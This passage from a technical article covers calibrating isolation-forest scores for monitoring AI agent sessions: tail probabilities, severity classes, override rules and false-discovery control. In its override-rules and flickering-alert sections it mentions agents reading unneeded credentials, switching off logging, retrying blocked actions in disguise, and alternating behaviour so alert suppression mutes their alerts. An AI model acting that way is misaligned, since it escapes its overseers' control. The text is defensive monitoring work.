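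The example company can easily hold out 99,999 records, which is one day's traffic. This doesn't weaken the forest, because each tree uses only 256 records. Calibration is harder for rare task types. If the company keeps half of its 4,200 migrations for calibration, the smallest tail probability it can assign to a migration is about 0.0005.

With a small calibration set, the true false-alarm rate can also be far from the intended one. Bates and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, but an operator has only one. With 999 records, flagging at p = 0.001 means flagging every session that scores above the highest calibration score. If that score is low by chance, the false-alarm rate is too high for as long as the set is in use. The chance that the true rate exceeds x is (1 − x)^999, so the rate has a 13.5% chance of being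 more than double the intended 0.1%. About one in seven companies that planned for 100 false alarms a day would get more than 200. With 99,999 calibration records, the threshold for the same rate is the hundredth-highest score, and the true rate would usually be within 20% of the intended one.

Bates and colleagues offer adjusted tail probabilities, and the operator chooses how likely they are to hold for a single calibration set, such as 90%. The adjusted probabilities are larger than the ordinary ones, so the monitor misses some anomalies it would otherwise catch.

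Sharing one calibration set also makes the tail probabilities of different sessions slightly dependent on each other. This matters if the operator combines them, for example with Fisher's method, which merges many tail probabilities into one test of whether a batch contains any outliers. Bates and colleagues calculate that when the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, a Fisher test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time. They also prove that a standard procedure for controlling false discoveries remains valid on average.

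### Estimating beyond the highest past score

Extreme value theory offers a way past the 1/(n + 1) limit, at the price of an assumption about the shape of the tail. For many distributions, the values above a high level u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, so that

P(score ≥ s) ≈ P(score ≥ u) × (1 + ξ(s − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The operator estimates the scale σ and the shape ξ from the scores above u. Here σ is a parameter of the tail, not the standard deviation of all scores.

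Suppose 100 of 10,000 calibration scores are above 0.60, and the fit gives σ = 0.03 and ξ = −0.2. A score of 0.70 then has an estimated tail probability of 0.01 × (1/3)^5, or about one in 24,000. The smallest value the conformal formula could give is one in 10,001. But if ξ were −0.1 with the same σ, the estimate would be about one in 5,800. With 100 scores, the standard error of ξ is around 0.08, which is too large to distinguish reliably between these two values of ξ.

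A negative ξ also puts an upper limit on the score, here 0.60 + 0.03/0.2 = 0.75. Any session above that limit would get a tail probability of exactly zero, although an isolation forest with standard settings can produce scores up to about 0.93. The fit also assumes the tail is smooth. If most of the scores above 0.60 belong to migrations, the curve describes how migrations vary and may be wrong for everything else.

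### Calibration with labels

Converting the raw score into the chance that a session deserves attention requires labelled sessions. Many people wrongly assume the score already is that chance. The simplest method is to count how many reviewed sessions with similar scores deserved attention. If reviewers have read 300 sessions that scored between 0.70 and 0.72, and 12 of them deserved attention, a score in that range means about a 4% chance.

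Smoother methods use all the labels together. Platt scaling fits the curve 1/(1 + e^(−(as + b))), choosing a and b to match the labels. Isotonic regression fits steps that never go down as the score rises, which assumes less about the curve's shape than Platt scaling but needs more labels. Beta calibration fits a more flexible curve than Platt scaling.

Röchner and colleagues note that such methods may not give good probabilities for the rarer class when the classes differ greatly in size. One remedy is to draw several balanced samples, with as many normal records as anomalies, fit a curve to each and average the results. The operator must then remember that the resulting probabilities assume half of all sessions deserve attention. A 90% probability on balanced data means odds of 9 to 1. If only one session in 10,000 deserves attention, the odds become 9 to 9,999, and the probability is about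 0.09%.

Reviewers mostly read flagged sessions, so there are few labels for sessions with low scores. Labelling a random sample of the other sessions would add some, but very few of those sessions would deserve attention. An operator with many labels may do better to replace the isolation forest with a supervised model. In the IPv6 test, a random forest trained on 1,000 labelled packets had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.83, both about double the isolation forest's.

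### Comparing the methods

| Method | Data needed | Guarantee | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut at 0.5 | None | None | Flags a large share of ordinary sessions |
| Contamination setting | A chosen share | The number of flags in the reference data | Share has little to do with harm; threshold too high for small datasets |
| Quantile | Held-out past scores | Approximate number of flags while traffic is stable | Too few scores near the threshold |
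| Gaussian scaling | Past scores | None | Common scores get high "probabilities" |
| Merlion's z-score | Past scores | As for quantiles | Conversion goes out of date after a refit |
| Conformal tail probability | Held-out normal records, exchangeable with new ones | False-alarm rate, on average over calibration sets | Cannot go below 1/(n + 1); unlucky small sets |
| Extreme value fit | About 100 or more scores in the tail | None for a finite sample | Wrong shape; zero probability for possible scores |
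| Supervised calibration | Reviewed sessions, including some with low scores | None for a finite sample | Too few harmful examples; wrong base rate |

For the example company, the conformal tail probability is the best starting point, because a day of traffic is easy to set aside for calibration and reviewers can plan around a known false-alarm rate. The company should also store the raw score, to rank sessions tied at the smallest probability, and recalculate the calibration scores whenever it refits the forest. After some months of reviews, it could add an estimate of how often sessions at each level deserved attention.

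## Assigning severity classes

A tail probability measures only how rare a score is among normal sessions, so the operator also needs severity classes to decide what to do about a session. Since a class is only useful if it triggers a particular response, the operator should first list the responses the company can carry out, then define a class for each, and only then choose the scores at which the classes begin. The example company's list might look like this.

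| Class | Who acts | How soon | What they may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A reviewer, who reads a sample | Within a week | Label the session, suggest a new rule or feature |
| Medium | A reviewer, who reads every session | The same working day | Contact the customer, switch off one tool |
| High | The engineer on call | Within 15 minutes | Pause the customer's agent, revoke its credentials, start undoing its changes |

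The forest scores a session only after it ends, so the engineer on call cannot prevent what the session did, but they can stop the same agent's next sessions and limit the damage. If nobody with that authority works at night, the company cannot keep the 15-minute promise unless it hires someone or lets software pause the agent until a person has reviewed the alert. A separate severity class is useful only if it leads to a different response, so there is no point in separating medium and high alerts if reviewers treat them the same way.

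### Cut-points for 100,000 sessions a day

Suppose the company sets the cuts at tail probabilities of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. Multiplying the width of each range by 100,000 gives the expected number of alerts in that range from normal traffic alone.

| Class | Tail probability | Alerts a day from normal sessions |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.0001 or less | 10 |
| Medium | Above 0.0001, up to 0.001 | 90 |
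| Low | Above 0.001, up to 0.01 | 900 |

If a high alert takes half an hour to investigate and a medium one ten minutes, these two classes take 20 hours of work a day. Reading all 900 low alerts at five minutes each would take another 75 hours, so the reviewers read only a sample of 45 a day, which takes just under four hours.

The highest cut needs at least 9,999 calibration records. With exactly that number, the cut is the highest calibration score, and an unlucky calibration set could more than double the ten high alerts a day expected from normal traffic. With 99,999 records, the cut is the tenth-highest score, and the long-run rate would be between 7 and 13 a day for about two in three calibration sets.

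Rare task types can't reach the highest severity class by score. If the company compares migrations only with other migrations, even the strangest one of the year would be a medium alert, because its tail probability can't fall below about 0.0005.

### Schemes that divide up the score

Several monitoring products assign severity from an anomaly score alone. Elastic, which sells software for searching and monitoring logs, gives each anomaly a score from 0 to 100 and labels it "warning" up to 25, "minor" up to 50, "major" up to 75 and "critical" above that. Its detector uses time series models instead of an isolation forest, but the score has a similar meaning because it depends only on how improbable the data are. In Elastic's example, a service for quoting air fares handled 179 requests in five minutes when about 60 were typical. The software calculated a probability of 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ and a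 score of 91, which is critical. An attack or a popular sale could have caused the extra requests.

An anomaly's severity class in Elastic can also change over time. The software scores each anomaly relative to the others that the same job has seen, so it lowers the scores of earlier anomalies when a bigger one arrives. A critical anomaly may later become minor, although the alert is based on the initial score. A software update can have a similar effect. After version 6.5 changed how scores are normalised, Elastic found more minor and major anomalies in its example. An operator who ties responses to these classes should store the class each alert had when it was raised, and recount the alerts in each class after an update.

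The same band name can also mean different things in different products. ServiceNow's *Configure anomaly score thresholds* describes a scale from 0 to 10 divided into five severities, with scores from 8 to 9 labelled "Major" by default. Elastic's "major" band starts halfway up its scale. ServiceNow lets administrators change the thresholds, which makes it clear that someone has to choose them.

A second design selects the most extreme of the points the forest has already flagged. In *A Novel Evaluation Metric for Unsupervised Learning in AIS-Based Maritime Anomaly Detection*, Gocer, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) fitted an isolation forest to 500,000 ship position reports from a single day of US data. With contamination set to 0.001, the forest flagged 498 reports. They took the most anomalous 2% of those and called a report extreme if it also met at least one of five conditions, such as a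 large jump in position or a long gap between messages. Ten reports qualified, which is about 2% of 498, so the conditions seem to have removed none.

In one of the extreme reports, a ship's position jumped 74 kilometres between two messages sent 6,864 seconds apart. That is an average speed of 21.0 knots, close to the 20.2 knots the ship had reported, so it had probably kept sailing while its messages failed to arrive. It may instead have switched off its transmitter to hide something. The score does not show which explanation is right, and the data had no labels that could.

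A cut at the top 2% of flagged records also labels about ten of every 500 flags as extreme, whether the day is quiet or disastrous. The number of flags varies more. In the next 500,000 reports, Gocer and colleagues counted 138 anomalies instead of the 500 expected from the contamination setting, with between 2 and 69 in each batch of 100,000.

### Why rarity is a poor measure of severity

If the example company's 300 daily migrations all get the highest scores in a forest fitted on all traffic, they fill the top 0.3%. All 100 high and medium alerts from normal traffic would then be migrations that customers had asked for, and a slightly odd session in which the AI emailed private data to a stranger would be a low alert at best.

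Scores also stop rising once a value is outside the range of the reference data. A session that contacted 4,000 hosts may therefore rank no higher than one that contacted 40, although the larger session could do far more damage.

Anomali's *fit IsolationForest*, a manual page for a security product, shows how easily anomaly scores get confused with severity. It misleadingly calls the forest's output a "continuous severity score", but correctly warns that the method detects statistical anomalies rather than malicious intent and that analysts should confirm an anomaly before escalating it.

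Little evidence shows how such scores relate to people's judgments of severity. Henshaw and Karmakar (2026), in *From Noise to Signal*, wrote 75 scenarios from login activity on a test network and gave each a severity from 0 to 5 before looking at any detector's results. They counted scenarios of severity 2 or more as anomalies, which gave 51 anomalies and 24 normal cases. One of the detectors was the random cut forest in OpenSearch, a log-analysis system. It is related to the isolation forest and also isolates records by random cuts.

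The random cut forest raised no false alarms but caught only 13 of the 51 anomalies. It caught 3 of the 20 at severity 2 (15%) and 10 of the 31 at severities 3 to 5 (32%), a difference that could easily be chance with so few cases. Even if the difference is real, the forest missed about two thirds of the scenarios at severities 3 to 5. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, caught 45 of the 51, with two false alarms. The comparison favoured the language model because it read descriptions written by people, along with a list of suspicious signs, while the forest had only numerical measurements.

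Henshaw and Karmakar's severity scale mostly describes how sure the reviewer is, with little about how much damage the behaviour could do. Level 2 is suspicious behaviour that needs investigation, level 4 is a high-confidence sign of malicious or automated activity, and level 5 is a critical attack pattern. An operator should rate confidence and potential damage separately, because a doubtful sign that an agent is deleting a customer's database calls for a faster response than proof that it ignored a formatting instruction.

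*Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) provides better evidence that the kind of event matters more than its rarity. The study tested an isolation forest and two other methods on 74,909 security alerts that analysts had judged, about half of which were real threats. Many alerts had identical features, so the researchers grouped those alerts and ranked the groups. In the forest's 32 highest-ranked groups, the benign share was only 4.1%.

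That good result depended on one of the seven features, the category that the alerting software had already assigned to each alert. Without it, the benign share rose to 88.4%, which is much worse than choosing alerts at random. The category alone had an AUC of 0.995, but the forest that combined it with the other six features had an AUC of 0.713, so combining them apparently lost most of the category's predictive value.

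These figures need some caution because a logistic regression trained on the same seven features reached only 0.798, which is hard to reconcile with one of those features reaching 0.995 on its own. Ghifiardi and Rachman also warn that past analyst verdicts may have influenced the categories. Still, the result suggests that an operator who knows what kind of act a session included should use that knowledge directly.

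### Crossing rarity with consequence

A simple way to assign severity is to use a table with rows for rarity and columns for consequence. The example company could have separate columns for sessions that only read data, sessions that made changes the company can reverse, and sessions that took an external or irreversible action. An external action is one that sends data or makes a change outside the customer's own workspace. The worst action in a session determines its column.

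| Tail probability | Read-only | Reversible change | External or irreversible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.01 | No alert | No alert | No alert |
| Above 0.001, up to 0.01 | No alert | Low | Medium |
| Above 0.0001, up to 0.001 | Low | Medium | High |
| 0.0001 or less | Medium | High | High |

To fill in the columns, the company assigns each tool a consequence level in advance. A search tool only reads. An edit is reversible if version control keeps the old file, but an email is not. A tool that runs arbitrary commands is harder to classify, because a command can list a folder or erase a disk. The company has to inspect each command or assume it is destructive. It should also count attempts that fail, so that a destructive command that times out, like the one in OpenAI's replays, still falls in the last column.

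Suppose 30% of normal sessions only read data, 60% make reversible changes and 10% take an external or irreversible action, in the same proportions at every level of rarity. With the table, normal traffic would then produce 16 high, 147 medium and 567 low alerts a day, and the other 270 of the original 1,000 alerts would disappear.

The assumption of equal proportions is optimistic. If each tool call has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the share that Anthropic estimated for its public interface, an ordinary session of 14 calls has an 11% chance of including at least one irreversible call, and a session of 2,310 calls is practically certain to include one. Rare sessions are often long, so they tend to fall in the last column. In the worst case, all 100 sessions with a tail probability of 0.001 or less would fall there, and the company would have 100 high alerts a day. The company should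 count the past sessions in each cell before it promises a response time.

*Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) describes a more elaborate version of the same idea. Drew, Brautbar and colleagues work at the security company CrowdStrike and look for people who misuse its platform, for example by logging in with a stolen account and switching off detections. They note that anomaly detection alone does not reliably separate malicious from benign events, since a rare company VPN can raise the score without indicating abuse.

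Their system uses an isolation forest twice. First the forest discards the events that look ordinary. Then its score becomes one of six inputs to a risk score, alongside scores for the internet address, the browser, the customer's account, related security tickets and the events themselves. Investigators ranked the warning signs behind those scores from "somewhat bad" to "extremely bad", and also ranked some reassuring signs. The risk score for one source of data is

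R = max(0, min(1, b + D + L − G))

where b is a starting value, D comes from the worst tier of signs present, L adds smaller amounts for lower tiers and G subtracts for reassuring signs. If the worst tier has t signs, its contribution is

D = W(1 − e^(−αt))

W is the tier's weight, and α controls how quickly additional signs lose their effect. The worst sign is meant to dominate, so that many minor oddities can't outrank one grave act, but whether it does depends on the weights. Suppose, for example, that α = 1 and "very bad" signs have a weight of 0.5. Any number of them together contributes less than 0.5. If "extremely bad" signs have a weight of 0.8, a single one contributes 0.51 and always outranks them. With a weight of 0.7, it contributes only 0.44, and three "very bad" signs outrank it with 0.48.

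The final risk score is the weighted sum of all six inputs, rescaled to between 0 and 1, divided by 1 + W₀(1 − anomaly score). If W₀ is 1 and the rescaled sum is 0.6, the final risk is 0.55 for an anomaly score of 0.9 and 0.40 for an anomaly score of 0.5. The anomaly score can therefore raise or lower the risk considerably, but it cannot make the risk high on its own unless its weight in the sum is large.

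On CrowdStrike's past data, an isolation forest used as a filter kept every known case of abuse when the contamination was set to 20%, but only 40% of them when it was 2.5% or less. At the example company, a setting of 20% would pass on 20,000 sessions a day, and 2.5% would pass on 2,500. The low class begins at a tail probability of 0.01, which is stricter than both settings. If agent sessions resembled CrowdStrike's events, which nobody has shown, more than half of the serious cases would never enter the table.

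The full system caught 39% of 28 known cases, against 4% for the existing rules, and sent investigators 30% fewer alerts. Drew and colleagues tuned the weights on the same data, so their live trial is better evidence. Over five months, investigators confirmed 23 of the 173 alerts they reviewed from the new system (13.3%) and 71 of 1,925 from the rules (3.7%), so the rules still found more cases in total. The high-priority rules had missed 19 of the new system's 23 cases. The trial did not test the forest without the risk factors, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from adding consequence.

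### Acts that override the score

Some acts should trigger a rule that raises a high alert, however ordinary the rest of the session looks. The first row of the table produces no alerts, so without such rules a harmful session with unremarkable totals would go unnoticed. For the example company, these acts might include reading credentials that the task does not need, switching off logging, deleting backups, and retrying a blocked action in disguised form. A rule does not need the session's totals, so it can trigger before the tool runs.

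The list works only if it is short and each act on it has no legitimate use in the service. If 0.1% of normal sessions read a credential file for good reasons, a rule that flags those reads would add 100 high alerts a day. The company should test each proposed rule on past sessions and narrow it until nearly everything it catches would justify waking someone.

Rules that lower an alert's severity class are riskier than rules that raise it, because an attacker who learns of one can use it to make an attack look less severe. In CrowdStrike's formula, reassuring signs subtract from the risk, and with some weights, several of them could cancel out a serious warning sign. It is safer to let a reassuring sign, such as a migration the customer scheduled in advance, move an alert from medium to low, but never lower a class set by an override.

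Three invented sessions show how the parts fit together. In the first, an agent reads 900 web pages for a market survey. In the second, an agent emails a spreadsheet to an address outside the customer's company. In the third, an agent fixes a small bug and, while doing so, opens an unrelated file of passwords.

| Session | Tail probability | Class by score alone | Worst action | Final class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
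| Market survey | 0.00004 | High | Read-only | Medium |
| Emailed spreadsheet | 0.0006 | Medium | External | High |
| Bug fix with password file | 0.2 | No alert | Listed act | High |

The survey is still read the same day, because even a "read-only" task can leak private data by including it in the address of a web request. The email may be what the customer wanted, but if it wasn't, calling the recipient early may be the only remedy.

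### Checking the classes

The severity classes work if the share of alerts that reviewers confirm as harmful rises from low to medium to high. Suppose that, under the cuts by score alone, each class catches three of the ten sessions a day that deserve attention, and the forest misses the tenth. The confirmed share would be 3 in 13 for high alerts (23%), 3 in 93 for medium (3.2%) and 3 in 903 for low (0.3%). One day's figures would be too noisy to show this pattern. After 30 days, reviewers would have read 390 high alerts and could estimate the share at 19% to 27%. For medium alerts, the range would be about 2.6% to 3.9%. A sample of 1,350 low alerts would include only four or five confirmed cases, but that would be enough to tell the classes apart.

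If two neighbouring classes have similar shares of harmful sessions, the cut between them probably serves no purpose. This test is harder to apply when the classes also reflect consequence, because the table moves some sessions to a higher class based on the harm they could cause. High alerts might then include a larger share of harmless sessions than medium alerts and still need a faster response. Reviewers should therefore record both whether each session was harmful and how quickly it needed a response. The share that needed an immediate response should be greatest in the high class.

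*Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012) describes a successful check of outlier strength against expert judgment. The records of 4,486 heart-surgery patients were searched for unusual decisions about drugs and laboratory tests, and a panel of 15 critical care experts judged 222 of the resulting alerts. The share of useful alerts ranged from 25% to 66% and was highest for the strongest outliers. The models were support vector machines, not isolation forests, and they compared each decision with those made for patients in a similar condition. This supports comparing sessions with others of the same task type before using rarity to assign severity.

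For a check that takes less work, Elastic's *Troubleshooting and FAQ* recommends keeping a record of real incidents and seeing how well the anomaly scores match it. This works only for incidents that someone discovered without the monitor, such as through a customer's complaint. If the company learns of incidents only through the monitor, the scores will look better than they are.

Ghifiardi and Rachman use this check to define three tiers, which a method satisfies if at most 10%, 30% or 50% of the alerts it selects are benign. The limits make explicit how much of analysts' work may be wasted, but they suit a setting in which half of all alerts are threats. In the example, 77% of high alerts are false, so the class would fail even the loosest tier, though it may be worth investigating ten false alerts a day to catch three real ones.

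None of these shares mean much if reviewers disagree about what is harmful. The company can give the same sessions to two reviewers, hide the monitor's class from both, and compare their answers. Raw agreement is misleading when serious cases are rare. Suppose two reviewers each mark 10 of 100 sessions as high and agree on 90 of the 100. By chance alone they would agree on 82, because both mark most sessions as not high. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

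κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44

The value is mediocre because, of the 15 sessions that at least one reviewer marked as high, only five were marked high by both. The usual fix is to rewrite the class definitions around observable facts, such as "data left the customer's workspace", and have the reviewers classify the sessions again.

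### Repeated alerts and flickering classes

Several medium alerts from one source can be more worrying than any of them alone. The company might raise a customer's case to high after three medium alerts in a day. If it has 5,000 customers of equal size and the 147 daily medium alerts from normal traffic fall among them at random, some customer's case would be raised by chance about once in seven weeks. But a customer with a tenth of all the traffic would collect about 15 medium alerts on a normal day and trigger the rule every day. The limit should therefore grow with the number of sessions the customer runs.

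Elastic's software also gives longer anomalies higher scores than short spikes by default, because short ones are often glitches in the data. This is reasonable for server measurements, but for agents it should not apply to the last column of the table, where a single brief action can do all the damage.

Flickering occurs when the company scores the same agent repeatedly, for example with a new record every hour during a long run. Suppose four successive tail probabilities are 0.00009, 0.00012, 0.00008 and 0.00015. If the class can go down as well as up, it changes from high to medium, then to high and to medium again, although hardly anything has changed in the run. The engineer on call gets two urgent messages about one run and may start to ignore them.

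One remedy is to wait for confirmation. Hauskrecht and colleagues computed two anomaly scores for each medical decision, a day apart, and used the lower one, so an alert required both to be high. The equivalent for tail probabilities is to use the larger of the last two. In the example above, this would give 0.00012, 0.00012 and 0.00015, and the run would stay at medium throughout. However, waiting delays alerts by one record, and a short burst of misconduct would never reach the high class.

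Separate thresholds for entering and leaving a class avoid that delay. Elastic's *Activation and recovery thresholds in the experimental alerting system (Alert mode only)* describes such settings as a way to reduce noise from brief spikes and rapid alternation. The example company could raise a run to high as soon as its tail probability is 0.0001 or less, and lower it only after three consecutive records above 0.0003. The four records above would then produce one high alert that stays open.

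Elastic's standard alerting instead mutes alerts that change status too often. According to Elastic's *View and manage alerts*, an operator can class an alert as "flapping" if it changes status at least six times in the last ten runs, and the software then suppresses the actions that a status change would trigger. This would be dangerous for the high class, since an agent whose behaviour alternates between strange and ordinary could cause the software to suppress the actions its own alerts should trigger. High alerts should stay open until a person closes them, even if every later record looks normal.

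## Keeping false alarms manageable

When severity is based on score alone, the example company's high class contains about ten false alarms for every three sessions that deserve attention, and the ratio is much worse in the lower classes. This is mainly because so few sessions deserve attention, so improving the forest would solve only part of the problem.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose the monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1% and catches eight of the day's ten important sessions. The other 99,990 sessions are normal and produce about 1,000 false alarms, so precision is about 0.8%. A stricter threshold might lower the false-alarm rate to 0.1% but catch only five important sessions. There would still be about 100 false alarms, and precision would be under 5%.

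If π is the share of sessions that deserve attention, d the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Here π is 0.0001. If the monitor catches five of the ten, f must be about 0.00005, or five false alarms a day, for half of its alerts to be correct.

This argument is well known in computer security from Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare intrusions are. In a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions, even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% would be real. The detection rate matters much less, since a detector that caught only 70% of intrusions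 would still have 58% real alarms at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000.

### Alert fatigue

Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may stop taking any alarm seriously. Axelsson thought that most operators would lose faith in a detector if half its alarms were false. He knew of no experiments on this in intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of industrial control in settings such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. He also cites advice from 1948 that an intruder should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when guards are more used to false alarms.

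More recent evidence is mixed. In the CrowdStrike trial described earlier, investigators confirmed only 3.7% of the alerts from the existing rules but still found 71 cases of abuse, so people can do useful work at very low precision. Those figures don't show how many real cases the investigators dismissed. Anthropic's reviewers, as noted earlier, sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives. Fifty per cent is not a firm limit, so a company should check its own reviewers' accuracy as the number of alerts grows.

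*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every signal is expensive for the operator, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise, though waiting is a poor response to an irreversible action.

### False alarms typical of an isolation forest

Rare legitimate tasks, such as the company's migrations, are probably the largest source of false alarms. If they score higher than the harmful sessions, any threshold that excludes them will also exclude the harmful sessions. Comparing them with similar tasks helps, as described earlier, but the company will always have some tasks too rare to train a separate forest on.

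Ordinary records at the edge of the reference data also cause false alarms. In the earlier example with 256 evenly spaced values, the largest scored about 0.66 and the middle ones about 0.48. With twelve features, the effect depends on how the features vary together. If all twelve rise in step with session length, they act as a single feature, and the longest ordinary session still scores about 0.66. If they vary independently, that session is probably unremarkable in most of them and scores closer to 0.48. This is another reason to replace some counts with rates.

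The forest's cuts along the axes also cause errors. *Enhancing interpretability and generalizability in extended isolation forests* (Arcudi, Frizzo and colleagues, 2024) describes artefacts in which clearly anomalous points get low scores, so the forest misses them. If the operator lowers the threshold to catch those points, more ordinary sessions are flagged too, which adds false alarms. Slanted cuts reduce the artefacts. Arcudi and colleagues also propose EIF+, a version of the extended forest that places its cuts differently and had higher average precision than the extended forest throughout their tests.

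Changes in traffic over time can cause false alarms too, even if the forest was well calibrated at the start.

### The false discovery rate

A tail probability limits how often the monitor flags a normal session, but reviewers care more about how many of the flagged sessions are normal. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among flagged sessions, counted as zero when the monitor flags nothing. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, interpret it as wasted investigation effort divided by total investigation effort.

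The standard way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The operator chooses a target α, sorts the m tail probabilities from smallest to largest, and finds the largest k for which

kth smallest tail probability ≤ kα/m

The procedure flags the k sessions with the smallest tail probabilities. If nearly all sessions are normal, a cut at tail probability t flags about mt normal ones. If the cut flags k sessions in total, the share of false alarms among them is about mt/k, which is at most α when t is at most kα/m.

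Suppose there are ten sessions and the target is 20%. The five smallest tail probabilities are 0.004, 0.03, 0.07, 0.075 and 0.2, and the other five are all above 0.2. The limits for the five smallest are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. The fourth value is the last one within its limit, so the procedure flags the four sessions with the smallest probabilities, including the third, even though 0.07 is above its limit of 0.06.

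Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below the target, on average over calibration sets, even though the tail probabilities are all computed from the same calibration set.

### How much calibration data it takes

With a 10% target and 100,000 sessions, the procedure can flag ten equally extreme sessions only if their tail probabilities are at most 10 × 0.1/100,000, or 0.00001. With n calibration records, the smallest possible tail probability is 1/(n + 1), so the company needs about 100,000 records. The table gives the approximate requirement for other cases.

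| Target | One extreme session | Ten | One hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 50% | 200,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| 90% | 111,000 | 11,000 | 1,100 |

Results are erratic when there is barely enough calibration data. Suppose the company has 99,999 calibration records, and eight harmful sessions outscore all of them. Each of the eight then has a tail probability of 0.00001, which is low enough to be flagged only if at least ten sessions reach that level. At least two normal sessions would therefore also have to outscore every calibration record, and the chance of that is about one in four. Otherwise the procedure flags nothing. With 124,999 calibration records, it would flag all eight harmful sessions even if no normal session outscored the calibration set.

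Harmful sessions left in the calibration set can cause the same failure, because they raise the tail probabilities of new harmful sessions. If eight of those left in score as high as today's eight, a typical harmful session gets a tail probability of about 0.00005, five times too high. Reviewers should read the highest-scoring calibration sessions, perhaps the top hundred, and remove the harmful ones. They should keep the strange but legitimate ones, or similar sessions will look more extreme than they are.

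*Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) uses the term "resolution collapse" for cases where the smallest possible tail probability is above the cut-off. It proposes fitting a smooth curve to the calibration scores, which allows smaller tail probabilities. In the paper's tests, this restored detection where the ordinary calculation found nothing, but it gives up the finite-sample guarantee. Better procedures are unlikely to avoid the problem altogether. *Semi-supervised multiple testing* (Mary and Roquain, 2021) proves a limit for any method that has only a sample of normal behaviour to work from, and proves that the performance of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure follows that limit.

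A looser target may suit the company better. If the forest ranks eight harmful sessions at the very top, a 50% target would flag roughly 16 sessions, and a 90% target roughly 80, though the number would vary a lot from day to day. Nine false alarms for each real case may be acceptable if a missed case can lead to a customer losing its database.

### Experiments with isolation forests

Bates and colleagues tested the procedure with isolation forests on seven public datasets, including card payments, network connections and mammograms. They fitted and calibrated each forest on normal records only, with at most 2,000 calibration records. Each test set had up to 2,000 records, 10% of them outliers. They set the target at 20%. They also used Storey's correction, which estimates the share of normal records and relaxes the cut-off accordingly. This correction would make almost no difference at the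 example company, where 99.99% of sessions are normal.

The fourth column shows the share of outliers found with ordinary tail probabilities. The last column shows the share found with the adjusted probabilities from the calibration section, which are meant to hold for at least 90% of calibration sets.

| Dataset | Average false discovery rate | Rate exceeded by one calibration set in ten | Outliers found | Outliers found after adjustment |
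|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOI | 2.5% | 4.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Cover | 9.9% | 29.7% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Credit card | 19.1% | 22.8% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| KDDCup99 | 19.4% | 23.0% | 75.4% | 68.4% |
| Mammography | 18.7% | 28.6% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
| Digits | 20.2% | 26.6% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Shuttle | 19.6% | 22.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |

The average false discovery rate was near or below the target on every dataset, as the theory predicts. But the forests found practically no outliers on ALOI and Cover, even though forests in Azzari and Bicego's tests had an average AUC of 0.886 on Cover. The procedure can flag an outlier only if its score is higher than those of nearly all normal records, and a forest can have a good AUC even when few outliers score that high.

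The price of the adjustment varies. It cost almost nothing on Shuttle and about three quarters of the detections on Digits.

These results are also much better than the company should expect, because outliers were a thousand times more common in the tests than harmful sessions are in the running example. On the credit-card data, the figures imply that the procedure flagged about 1.8% of normal records. At that rate, the company would get about 1,800 false alarms a day while catching about seven harmful sessions.

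Bates and colleagues found more by testing records in groups. They divided records into batches of ten and combined the tail probabilities in each batch to identify batches that contained outliers. With a stricter target of 10%, they found 97% of such batches on Digits, 60% on Mammography and 18% on Cover. The company could treat a customer's sessions from one day as a batch. However, about half the records in each affected batch were outliers, so the method may not help much when a customer has one bad session among hundreds. A reviewer would also still have to find the bad sessions within the batch.

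### Later methods, dependence and sessions in sequence

Hennhöfer and colleagues provide a Python package, nonconform, that applies the procedure to existing detectors. With an isolation forest and 1,000 calibration records, it found 99% of the outliers in the Shuttle dataset, with a false discovery rate of 18% against a target of 20%. This is not a major advance, because Shuttle was already the easiest dataset for Bates and colleagues.

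The package can also use the same records for fitting and calibration. It divides the data into, say, ten parts, fits a forest on nine and scores the tenth, and repeats this until every record has a score from a forest fitted without it. For the 4,200 migrations, this would lower the smallest tail probability from about 1/2,100 to about 1/4,200. However, it requires fitting ten forests instead of one and gives a weaker guarantee.

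False alarms are harder to control when sessions influence one another, for example when one script starts hundreds of them. *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test on road-traffic data with this kind of dependence. With a 5% target, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure had false discovery rates of 7.2% on artificial anomalies and 8.9% on real events. A stricter version, Benjamini–Yekutieli, kept the rates at 4.1% and 3.8%, while recall fell from 0.76 to 0.72. The stricter version divides the target by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of sessions. For 100,000 sessions this sum is about 12, so the company would need about 1.2 million calibration records to flag ten sessions at a 10% target.

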